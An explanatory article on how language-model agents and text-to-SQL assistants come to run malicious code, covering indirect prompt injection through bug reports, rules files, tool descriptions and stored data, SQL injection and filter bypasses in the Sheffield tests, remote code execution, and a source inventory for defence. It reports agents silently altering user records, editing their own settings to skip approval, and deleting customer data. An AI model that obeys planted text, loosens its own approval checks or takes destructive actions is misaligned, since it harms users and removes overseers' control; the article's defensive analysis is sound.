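# Malicious code from language models, and the risk of giving them access to systems

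## How a language model comes to run code, and how outsiders' text can steer it

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the end. Computer code is also text, so a model trained on enough of it can write programs, database queries and system commands, which have no effect until a person or another program runs them.

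Many products now run the code that a language model writes. An agent is a language model connected to tools that act on what it writes. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, reads and edits software projects and can usually run commands on the machine it works on. A database assistant has a narrower use. An employee asks a question in English, the model writes a query, and the surrounding program sends the query to the company's database.

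These products can also end up running malicious code, meaning code that serves an attacker against the owner of the system it runs on. An attacker can cause this by publishing a web page or filing a bug report that the model reads while working, without having an account on the system or prompting the model directly.

In September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the hosting site GitHub began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These figures don't show how much of the drafted code was run, and they leave out agent use outside pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found that counting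 pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters they could detect from commits (individual saved changes).

### From prompt to action

A language model can act on files only through a surrounding program, which developers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works, and other coding agents work in much the same way.

First, the harness assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives at once. In Codex, the prompt includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Most of these items have a role, such as "system", "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give the content.

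The harness then sends the prompt to the model, usually over the network to the provider's servers, where software turns the text into tokens before the model processes it. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or read a file. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call. Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

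Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a harmless request through the cycle. A developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model's first output is a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, three fail, and the error messages go into the prompt. The model then outputs a request for the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness adds both. Next the model outputs an edit to auth.ts and a request to rerun the tests, and all three pass. Its last output is a one-line report to the developer, and the loop ends.

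The developer typed six words, and almost everything else that shaped the edit came from error messages and two source files. Whoever wrote those files therefore influenced what the model produced next. That was presumably a colleague in this case, but it could be anyone in a project that uses code from the internet. Anthropic's toolkit also returns each tool result in the same type of message that it uses for anything the user adds during the task, so the message type alone does not distinguish the developer's words from the output of a command.

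According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal. The user can have the harness ask before each command, but recent versions start in a mode where a classifier (a second automated check) reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. The harness keeps snapshots of files so that the user can undo edits, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database.

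### One sequence of tokens

A language model asked to summarise a stack of letters receives the request and the letters as one sequence of tokens. A human assistant would be expected to know which words are the instruction, but the model processes all the tokens in the same way, to compute what is likely to come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'". Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about coding assistants in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*: the developer's request, the project's files and any data fetched live all enter as a single stream.

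Developers try to mark the difference by putting tags around each passage in a prompt to show its role, and by training the model to give a user's request more authority than the text of a web page. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the text, and only the model's learned habits enforce them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how reliable those habits are. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's written reasoning. The result depended on the wording of the passages, and the tags made almost no difference. The classifier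 gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, when nothing in it should have counted as reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send private data to an outsider, and grouped them by how strongly the model internally registered the planted text as coming from a role other than its real one. In the lowest group 2% of attempts succeeded, and in the highest 70%. This is a correlation from a limited set of models, but the measurement predicted the outcome before the model had produced any of its response. It also fits the gardening result: a command inside a web page can gain a user's authority because it reads like something a user would write.

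### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read, so that it follows them instead of its proper instructions. Willison (2022) proposed the term in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a sentence but obeyed an order in the sentence. Willison pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. He hoped that model providers would offer separate inputs for the two, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

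In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. This matters a great deal when the public uses the model to reach somebody else's database, but little when the model runs on the attacker's own laptop with the attacker's own files, because the attacker then has nothing to gain.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never talks to the model plants instructions in material it reads during its task, such as a web page, an email, a document or imported code. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Greshake and colleagues concluded from their demonstrations that letting a model process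 untrusted text it has retrieved is comparable to running a stranger's code.

The problem has persisted as models have improved. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the security organisation OWASP puts prompt injection first in its 2026 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. "Excessive agency", roughly the risk of giving such an application too much power to act, comes third.

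### Five ways harmful code comes out of a model

Prompt injection is only part of the picture. A model can produce code that damages its owner's system in five ways:

1. A user openly asks for it. The model either refuses or complies.
2. A user hides it in an ordinary-looking question. The request reads like normal business, and the harm appears only in the query or command that the model writes in response.
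3. A third party plants instructions in material the model reads. The user is innocent and has asked for something reasonable.
4. Someone has tampered with the model or with an add-on. The model may contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Or the user may have installed a file of ready-made instructions (a "skill" or "rule file") that a stranger wrote with bad intent.
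5. The model takes a harmful step with no attacker involved. It misreads the situation and deletes the wrong thing.

Liu and colleagues tested planted instructions on the 2025 versions of two popular coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Their test system loaded a poisoned rule file into a real project, gave the assistant a normal coding task and recorded which commands it ran. Across 314 planted texts, between 41% and 84% of attempts succeeded, depending on the set-up. The products have changed since, so these rates should not be read as current, but the kinds of harm are still relevant. The commands searched for stored passwords and keys, created new user accounts and changed login settings, all with the developer's privileges. The assistants also adapted as they worked. For example, one started searching the whole disk for credentials, then narrowed the search to the user's home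 folder because the wider search was slow. If an attacker can rely on the assistant to adapt in this way, they don't need to know how the victim's machine is laid out.

When no attacker is involved, the result is not strictly malicious code, because it serves nobody, but the damage can look the same. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the agent, Cursor, and the model behind it, Claude Opus, but much of the internet blamed Crane (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* covers another case. Junctions are Windows folders that redirect to another location on the disk. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security vendor Cyera, which sells protection against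 such damage, has collected 188 cases that involved no attacker. The count includes only cases Cyera could find, so it doesn't show how often agents go wrong.

All five differ from code that is merely insecure. Insecure code does what its owner wants but contains a weakness, such as a login page that accepts input it should reject. It causes harm only if somebody later finds the weakness and uses it, whereas harmful code does its damage when it runs. A team that checks generated code only for known weaknesses could approve a command that has none but deletes the customer records. The two categories overlap when an attacker steers a model into leaving a weakness on purpose, because the code is then malicious even though it looks insecure.

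### When it does serious harm

An outsider can do serious harm through a code-writing model only if three conditions hold at once: untrusted text reaches the model, something runs the code the model generates, and that code has permissions useful to an attacker. Untrusted text is text that someone other than the operator or an authorised user could have written.

Suppose a small company lets a coding agent work through bug reports from the public. The agent reads a report, runs commands to reproduce the fault and writes a fix. It runs on a developer's laptop, which has a file containing the password to the customer database. A stranger submits a report that includes an instruction to send that file to an outside address, and if the agent follows it, the stranger gets the password.

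If the agent instead works only from reports that the company's own testers write, and cannot access the web, the stranger's text never enters the prompt, so the attack cannot begin.

If the agent can read the public reports but cannot run anything, a planted instruction may still affect its output. That output is only a suggestion, though, and a developer who notices an odd command can discard it. However, Liu and colleagues found that switching off an assistant's access to the terminal does not fully solve the problem, because harmful instructions can end up in the project's source files, which the developers later run themselves.

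Another option is to leave both of those as they were and run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside it can reach. In this case, the sandbox contains a copy of the project but no password and no outside connection, so the command runs but there is nothing for it to send. The stranger might still damage the copy or slip something into the proposed fix, but that is a smaller loss, and a reviewer has a chance to catch it.

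David C suggests a way to gauge the third part. He writes that the impact of a successful injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. Someone deciding whether to connect a model to a system can therefore list every tool and permission the model would have and consider the worst an attacker could do with them. If that would be intolerable, one of the three parts has to be removed, and some system designs guarantee that one is absent.

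The three-part condition covers outsiders, and it fits some of the five ways better than others. When a user hides a harmful request in a question, the untrusted text is the user's own. A backdoored model took in the hostile material during training, so screening its inputs now may be too late. At PocketOS, by Crane's account, there was no hostile text. An agent ran a destructive command that its permissions allowed. Blocking outsiders' text would not have prevented the deletion of customer data, but denying the agent permission to delete that data would have, whatever the reason for the command.

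## A worked case: questions that made database assistants write harmful queries

Database assistants are simpler than coding agents, and researchers used them early on to test whether a stranger's words could turn into a harmful command. In *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested six commercial products that turned questions into queries. The group, led from the University of Sheffield, first posted its results in November 2022, two months after Willison proposed the term prompt injection. Most of the companies have since fixed what the group reported, so the results don't describe the same products today.

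### How a value in a question becomes a command

Most business databases accept commands written in a language called SQL. A query names an operation (read, change or delete), a table, and usually a condition that the rows must meet. Text-to-SQL systems translate a question in ordinary language into such a query, and modern ones use a language model to do it.

Peng and colleagues used a small table of Harry Potter characters with two columns, name and affiliation. When a user asks which wizard's affiliation is Death Eaters, the model writes a query for the names in rows where the affiliation is "Death Eaters", and the database returns Voldemort. The model copies the phrase from the question into the query as the value to look for, with quotation marks to show where it begins and ends.

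If the question contains a stray quotation mark and a piece of SQL where the affiliation should be, and the model copies all of it into the query, the database reads the quotation mark as the end of the value and runs the rest as part of the query. This is SQL injection, which web developers have known about since the 1990s. The database receives the same query whether the model copied in the text or, as in the older version, the application's own code did.

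### What the Sheffield group tested

The group looked for three kinds of harm. Disclosure means revealing information that the user should not see, tampering means changing or deleting data, and denial of service means keeping the system so busy that nobody else can use it. To test disclosure, they asked only for technical details such as the database's user name and software version, not for the contents of other people's tables. Their tampering command deleted the system database that stores accounts and permissions. Their denial-of-service command repeated a trivial operation so many times that, by their estimate, it would occupy a modest server for nearly four years.

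Of the six products, only Baidu-UNIT ran the queries itself. It is a Chinese platform for building chatbots, and its clients include banking, telecommunications and aviation companies. The other five (ChatGPT as of February 2023, AI2SQL, AIHelperBot, Text2SQL and ToolSKE) returned the SQL to the user, and the testers ran it on their own database. All five produced SQL for all three harms, sometimes after the testers reworded the request. Text2SQL returned nothing for one phrasing but produced the harmful query for a paraphrase. One tampering attempt made ToolSKE stop working altogether, and the testers could not explain why.

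For those five products, the tests show that a translator will write harmful SQL when the user's text contains it. The only database damaged was the testers' own. A user who runs such output on their own database harms nobody else. The danger is to a company that builds one of these translators into its website, feeds it questions from strangers and runs whatever comes back, and the group tested no such company. "Exploited" is a fair word for Baidu-UNIT but too strong for the rest. Peng and colleagues are mostly careful in their wording, writing that the products "can be manipulated to produce malicious code".

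Given a garbled question, AI2SQL also wrote a condition that is always true, a common ingredient of SQL injection, although neither the question nor the table contained one. The query was malformed and would not have run. The testers suspected that the model had learned the pattern in training. In a separate experiment, they planted hidden triggers in four open models through the training data.

### What Baidu's protections stopped

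Baidu had already taken several precautions, and the testers got past some of them.

The database was read-only, which hindered tampering, and the group reports no successful tampering on Baidu. Read-only access could not prevent the other two harms, because looking up a user name and tying up a processor require only permission to read.

The platform also blocked answers that contained the database's own technical details, so the testers inferred them using an old technique called blind injection. They made the ordinary list of wizards appear or disappear depending on some fact about the hidden value, then worked out the value piece by piece from a series of harmless-looking answers. They recovered the database's name, its software version and a user name that included the server's private network address.

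A filter removed symbols such as quotation marks and equals signs from users' questions, but not from values stored in a table. The testers got hostile text past the filter by uploading their own table with the text in one of its cells. The attack they demonstrated therefore required a client's account at Baidu. A member of the public who could only type questions into a client's chatbot would still have faced the filter. The attack endangered Baidu, whose servers ran the query, and any clients who shared those servers.

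The database's name suggested that it ran in a sandbox, separate from the databases of Baidu's other services. A sandbox would have limited what an attacker could do with the disclosed details, but the denial-of-service query still disrupted the service. The platform reported an internal error, and further attempts to deploy on that server failed, though other machines in the cluster kept working.

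Baidu's security team rated all the reported flaws "Highly Dangerous" and paid the group a reward. The leak exposed configuration data but no customer records. The testers deliberately stopped there, so it is unknown whether they could have reached another client's data.

### The cure for SQL injection, and where it runs out

Parameterised queries reliably prevent ordinary SQL injection. The developer writes the query in advance, with a placeholder where the value belongs. The database works out the query's structure before it receives the value, then only compares the value with what is in the table. If someone submits a quotation mark followed by a command, the database searches the table for that exact text and finds no match. This holds for every possible input, including ones no developer has thought of.

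Peng and colleagues suggested borrowing the idea for text-to-SQL, by extracting the values from a question and sending them to the database only as data. That would block the attack on the wizard table, but it protects only the places where values go. In a text-to-SQL system, the model also chooses the operation, the table and the condition, which a developer would normally have written. If a user asks in plain English for the customer table to be deleted, the model can write a valid deletion with no stray quotation mark and no value to separate out.

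A developer can keep the full protection by writing all the queries beforehand and letting the model choose among them. But *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) points out that the developer must then predict all the data that future tasks will need, and people buy these assistants to ask questions that nobody predicted. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, still recommends parameterised queries against malicious SQL, together with read-only execution and checks on the output. When the model writes the whole query, most of the protection has to come from read-only execution and output checks.

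### Applications that ran whatever the model wrote

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested plain-English requests in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a small job-listings site with a chatbot, using LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to data. They gave the chatbot's database account full permissions. With LangChain's standard instructions, the chatbot deleted a table, changed records and listed every user's details when asked.

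The group then added rules to the chatbot's prompt that forbade it from modifying the database or returning another user's data. A direct request to delete a table now failed, but a more elaborate one succeeded. A user who claimed to be somebody else received that person's email address.

They also planted instructions in a job advert. When an innocent visitor asked about vacancies, the chatbot read the advert, replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, and then answered the question without mentioning the change. Controlling the email address is often enough to take over an account.

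This attack worked in all 30 runs, as did most of the seven attacks that the group present. The lowest success rate was 60%, for a planted claim that there were no vacancies. The group had already refined these attacks until they worked, so the rates measure how repeatable a finished attack is. A first attempt would presumably do worse.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on a bookshop application and tried four defences. Restricting the chatbot's database permissions stopped every attack that altered the database, but not those that read other people's data. To stop those, the group wrote a small program that rewrites each query before it runs, replacing every sensitive table with a version that holds only the current user's rows. If a model is tricked into requesting everyone's email address, the query returns only the current user's. Loading the user's own data into the prompt beforehand,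 so the chatbot didn't need to look it up, also stopped the attacks on private data. A second model that screened query results caught the planted text, though the group expected a targeted attack to get past it.

The rewriting program is the defence most like a parameterised query, because ordinary code sets the limit and nothing the model writes can change it. The program added about 0.002 seconds per query, compared with roughly 0.4 seconds for the second model. But it depends on a developer knowing which tables are sensitive and writing the right condition for each.

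The job site was a test bed with deliberately broad permissions. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) also reports that hired testers attacked five real applications and found all five vulnerable. An automated tool found 48% of the attacks the testers had found.

When an application runs code in a general programming language, the outsider may gain control of the whole server. Making a server run code of an outsider's choosing is called remote code execution (RCE). Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Liu and colleagues who tested coding assistants, studied this danger in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. They searched the source code of 11 toolkits for paths from a user's question, through the model, to a function that executes code. They found 20 vulnerabilities, usually because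 the toolkit ran the model's code without an adequate check.

The group then attacked 51 applications that seemed likely to contain such flaws. They succeeded on 17, achieving remote code execution on 16 and SQL injection on one. An attacker could have taken full control of the server on 14 of them.

The other 34 applications were not necessarily better defended. About 13 malfunctioned during the tests, and about 10 could not run code. Excluding those, 17 of the remaining 28 were compromised. The sample consisted of applications suspected of being vulnerable, so neither this fraction nor the overall 17 of 51 applies to applications in general. A few were protected because they ran the generated code in the visitor's browser, where it could not reach the server. According to Liu, Deng and colleagues, few developers choose this design because it supports fewer code libraries and can be very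 slow to load the first time.

Text-to-SQL tools have had this kind of flaw too. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* reports that prompt injection could lead to remote code execution in Vanna, a text-to-SQL library. Database permissions offer little protection against this because the attacker's code runs outside the database. More broadly, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in software built around language models.

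### The "inherently confusable deputy"

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has high privileges and someone with lower privileges gets it to use those privileges on their behalf. The chatbot on the job site is an example, because its database account could do anything, while the person who wrote the hostile advert had no account at all. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe several older kinds of web attack in these terms in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. In their analysis, the model usually passes an attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating a new weakness.

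David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which developers can repair. Parameterised queries work because a database handles instructions and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. A model processes both as a single sequence of tokens, with no such separation to enforce, and in his view training, tags and scanning for attacks only try to add one. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever cure prompt injection the way developers cured SQL injection. Designers should therefore limit the damage, and a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

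He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. On the job site, a chatbot answering a visitor would have only the visitor's permissions. After reading an advert, it would also lose any permissions that the advert's author lacked, so neither of them could use it to change a third person's email address.

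David C also worries about timing. He thinks language models could repeat the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

The evidence is mixed on whether better training will solve the problem. Of the seven models that Pedro and colleagues compared in 2023, GPT-4 was the hardest to mislead, and the email attack failed on it. On two weaker models, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the same attack changed the address but then became noticeable or got stuck in a loop. The group attributed this to the models' difficulty in following complicated planted instructions, which a more capable model would follow more easily. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) reports an application in which a multi-step attack of this kind failed with GPT-3.5 and succeeded with GPT-4.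 That is a single case, but it shows how improved capability can help the attacker.

In a more recent study, *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four models inside the same open-source database assistant, DB-GPT. When they planted SQL in stored data, 24% of attacks succeeded with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with Gemini 3 Flash, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2. Each model faced only 25 of these attacks, so successes ranged from 6 to 12, too few to rank the models. DeepSeek did worst on 10 of the study's 14 kinds of attack, so the choice of model matters. But none of the four resisted everything, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which had the highest rates for planted SQL, were not old or weak models at the time. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

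Even a large improvement from training would not make a model as reliable as a parameterised query. Suppose training makes a model so resistant that only one hostile request in 1,000 works. An attacker who can send 1,000 requests, each with that same independent chance, has a 63% probability of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). A parameterised query has no such failure rate for the values it covers. Training is still worth having, especially where attackers get few attempts or can do little damage, but the system's safety should not depend on it alone. A model with truly separate inputs for instructions and data would weaken the NCSC argument, which is about models as they now work, but more training of the present kind would not.

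### Database assistants in 2026

Wang and colleagues also tested six complete products, including the commercial services Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery assistant. They tested these two in May 2026 with default security settings. They wrote 25 attacks for each of their 14 techniques and did not adjust them after seeing the results. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for five of the techniques.

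| What the attacker did | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted SQL in stored data | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
| Combined permitted queries to work out protected data | 0% | 12% | 8–44% |
| Planted a false rule in a document | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| Asked for something that needs a very expensive query | 24% | 12% | 4–60% |
| Sent the assistant down many pointless lines of enquiry | 76% | 16% | 4–68% |

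An attack in the first two rows counts as a success if it has any unauthorised effect. The false rule succeeds if the answer is within 10% of the figure the attacker wanted, and the last two attacks succeed if the request uses more than five times the normal resources.

None of the 25 planted-SQL attacks on Databricks succeeded, and when it refused, it often cited a policy it had to follow. If the attacks had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. An attacker who studied Databricks in particular might also do better than a fixed list of attacks. Some of the figures for open-source assistants are low because one of them, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database, so the attacks had nothing to act on.

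Both commercial services were much easier to mislead than to hijack. For example, a planted file might contain a false rule that all revenue figures should be multiplied by 1.5. The assistant then runs a valid, read-only query and reports the wrong total, which a check for harmful SQL would not catch. The testers gave BigQuery these documents as plain text, so its 84% rate applies only once the false rule has reached the model.

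Denial of service, which took down one of Baidu's servers in the Sheffield tests, no longer requires a smuggled command. In one test, an open-source assistant called LAMBDA wrote a query that paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another the same size, about 190 trillion pairs in all. LAMBDA could not cancel a running query, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. A read-only account would also have allowed the query, but a time limit enforced by the database would have ended it.

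Harmful combinations of permitted queries are harder to prevent. Wang and colleagues describe someone who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total in all regions except North. If only one taxpayer lives in North, the difference between the two answers is the tax that person paid. Each query is acceptable by itself, so a system that checks queries one at a time will allow both.

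It is unclear how much harm such questions have done outside the laboratory. Pedro and colleagues write that public reports of customer databases destroyed in this way are still rare, which they attribute to limited disclosure and the newness of such systems. They also note that assistants often have broad database credentials. Wang and colleagues likewise report that in many deployments the assistant connects through one shared account that can read far more than most of its users are allowed to. Every request reaches the database under that account, so an analyst who asks for sample rows from every tax table can receive personal records that their own account could not open.

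## Finding where outsiders' text reaches a coding agent

Hostile text could reach the database assistants by only a few routes, mainly a typed question, a stored value or an uploaded document. There are many more routes to a coding agent, which in a single task may open dozens of files, read the output of every command it runs, look through a bug tracker and search the web. Anyone deciding whether to give one access to a system can start by listing everything it reads, then asking who can write to each source and what the agent could do after reading it.

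It matters who can write the text a coding agent reads because of indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues introduced in 2023. A company can control who logs in to its agent without controlling who posts to its public bug tracker.

### Listing the sources

The list begins with the text that the harness loads before work starts. This usually includes the project's settings and its rules file, which holds standing instructions such as which code style to use. The list then covers what each of the agent's tools can return. A tool for opening files can return anything in the project, including the documentation of third-party libraries. A terminal returns whatever a command prints, which may include a reply from somebody else's server.

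Some sources of outsiders' text are easy to miss. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in the coding editor Windsurf, which copied file names into the prompt, so an instruction in a file name could make the assistant leak data. They also point out that if a developer asks an assistant to summarise an inbox or a public chat channel, one unread message can be enough to take over the assistant. A list drawn up from memory will probably leave out such sources, so a better check is to run the agent on a few ordinary tasks, read the full prompts the harness sent to the model, and note where each passage came from.

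Outsiders' text can also reach an agent through files that an agent wrote earlier. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a misled agent could copy an attacker's instruction into a project file, where a fresh agent later picked it up. An agent's notes are therefore only as trustworthy as everything it had read before writing them.

### Who can write to each one

People other than a source's owner can often write to it. A company may pay for an error-tracking service and decide which employees can see the reports, while the key for submitting a report sits in the public code of its website. Listing that service as an "internal tool" would be misleading. It is more useful to record the least that someone needs to put text there, such as a free account, an employee's password or a key copied from the website's code.

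Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, rank attackers in a similar way. The least capable can post an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page), comment on code or publish a web page, but cannot get into private repositories. More capable attackers can also publish tools and extensions, and the most capable can also tamper with network traffic. Most of the attacks later in this section require only the first group's abilities, which nearly everyone with an internet connection has.

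The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data, such as an error tracker or a company's chat. The connection runs through a small program called an MCP server, which supplies a description of each tool. The model can then find and call the tools itself when they seem relevant.

Each connected tool therefore adds two sources to the list, because the model reads the tool's description as well as its replies. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* gives an example from Microsoft in which a supplier changes only the description of an invoice tool. The finance agent that uses the tool then sends it data about unpaid invoices while appearing to work normally.

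### What the agent could do next

An agent keeps all its permissions after reading hostile text, including those unrelated to the text's source. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack on GitHub's MCP server in which a stranger posts an issue containing a hidden instruction. The agent reads the issue, opens private data and releases it in a reply or a proposed change. The attack works because the agent's access token covers every repository the developer authorised, and the server does not ask for confirmation before each file is opened.

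An agent may also be able to extend its own permissions. Maloyan and Namiot report that text in an issue or a code comment could lead GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file so that it no longer asked before running commands. Any later injection could then run commands without the developer's approval. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval. When listing what an agent can do, it is worth checking whether it can change the file that sets its permissions.

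### An example inventory

Suppose a company called Fernhill sells a booking system to small hotels. Its coding agent runs on developers' laptops, which hold keys to Fernhill's cloud account, and can run any command the developer could ("full laptop access" in the table). The agent also runs on a separate server, where it starts whenever somebody files a public bug report or proposes a change. There it can read the code, run the tests, post replies and propose its own changes, but it has no cloud keys.

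| Source | Who can write to it | What the agent can do after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Fernhill's own code and documentation | Twelve employees, and outsiders whose changes an employee accepted | Full laptop access |
| Rules file | The employees, one of whom copied part of it from a public website | Full laptop access, in every session, because the harness always loads this file |
| Agent's settings file | The employees, and the agent itself | Whatever the settings allow, which may include skipping approval |
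| Downloaded libraries | Each library's maintainers, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | Full laptop access |
| Public bug reports | Anyone with a free account | On the server: run tests, reply in public, propose a change |
| Outsiders' pull requests | Anyone with a free account | On the server: the same, and the tests may include the outsider's own code |
| Error reports from the booking site | Anyone who copies the public key from the site | Full laptop access |
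| Web pages | The page's owner, and often anyone who can comment | Full laptop access |
| Team chat | Employees, and hotel owners invited to the support channel | Full laptop access |
| Replies from a payment company's test service | The payment company, and anyone who breaks into it | Full laptop access |
| Descriptions of connected tools | Whoever publishes each tool | Full laptop access, including the other connected tools |
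| Files the agent wrote earlier | Indirectly, anyone whose text it read at the time | Whatever the new session allows |

Fernhill should deal first with the rows where almost anyone can write the text and the agent has the most power, and the error reports are the clearest case. Strangers can also write the bug reports, but the agent that reads them on the server cannot reach the cloud keys. That protection disappears if a developer in a laptop session asks the agent to "look at report 212", because the text then reaches an agent with full laptop access. The inventory therefore has to cover how people use the agent as well as how Fernhill set it up.

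The row on pull requests includes a risk that doesn't require prompt injection. If an outsider's proposed change includes new tests and the agent runs them, the outsider's code runs on Fernhill's server. Software teams faced this risk before language models existed, but it is easier to forget when an agent runs tests on its own initiative.

The employees' row may not be safe, because Fernhill's code includes changes that outsiders proposed. An employee who checked those changes was probably looking for bugs rather than for sentences aimed at a model.

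### Rules files

In the tests where Liu and colleagues saw 41% to 84% of attacks succeed, every attack went through the rules file. Their test system, AIShellJack, used 314 planted texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do once inside a system.

The tests covered Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102, both versions from 2025, on five real projects. Success rates were similar across programming languages, and the attacks worked with Claude Sonnet 4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with Cursor choosing the model automatically. This suggests that the weakness was not specific to one model or one kind of project. Every test began with the poisoned file already in place, so the rates apply only to developers who have added such a file. Some developers download rules files from strangers, as they do skills and plugins, and others write their own.

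Liu and colleagues found that removing the assistant's terminal access does not end the risk, because the assistant can still write harmful code into files that developers run later. If nobody catches that code before release, it may also run on the company's live servers, which could hold customer data that the assistant never had access to.

An inventory should therefore describe an agent without a terminal as "can write code that people will run later", not as harmless. At Fernhill, this applies to the agent on the server, which can propose changes. A reviewer has to catch any malicious change before it can reach the hotels' booking data, and may be looking for one bad line among several hundred.

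### Other people's code

Developers often point an agent at unfamiliar code because they have not read it. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack that exploits this use, which they named Friendly Fire. They added hostile files to a copy of geopy, a popular library for looking up map coordinates. The user asked the agent to test the library's security. Text in the library's documentation presented an attacker's program as part of that job, and the agent ran it on the user's machine without asking for approval.

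The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not change it for the other models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the planted files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 identified an inconsistency in the program, but both ran the program anyway. The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate.

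It also required each product to be in the kind of mode described earlier, where a classifier approves most commands in the user's place. At the time, users had to switch this mode on, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, which limited the finding to those who had done so. By late August, Anthropic had made the mode Claude Code's default, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

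AI Now reported the attack to both companies, although their policies for security reports did not cover it. Neither had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. Anthropic had earlier issued three patches for attacks through configuration files, and Claude Code warns users and asks whether they trust a folder before it accepts such files. Ordinary documentation does not trigger that warning, so an inventory can include two files in the same folder, by the same author, that have very different protection.

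The institute advises against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also concludes that agents are unfit for cyber defence in critical settings. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disputes that conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agrees that a model update cannot fix the weakness, but he blames a set-up that puts untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a safety classifier to protect it.

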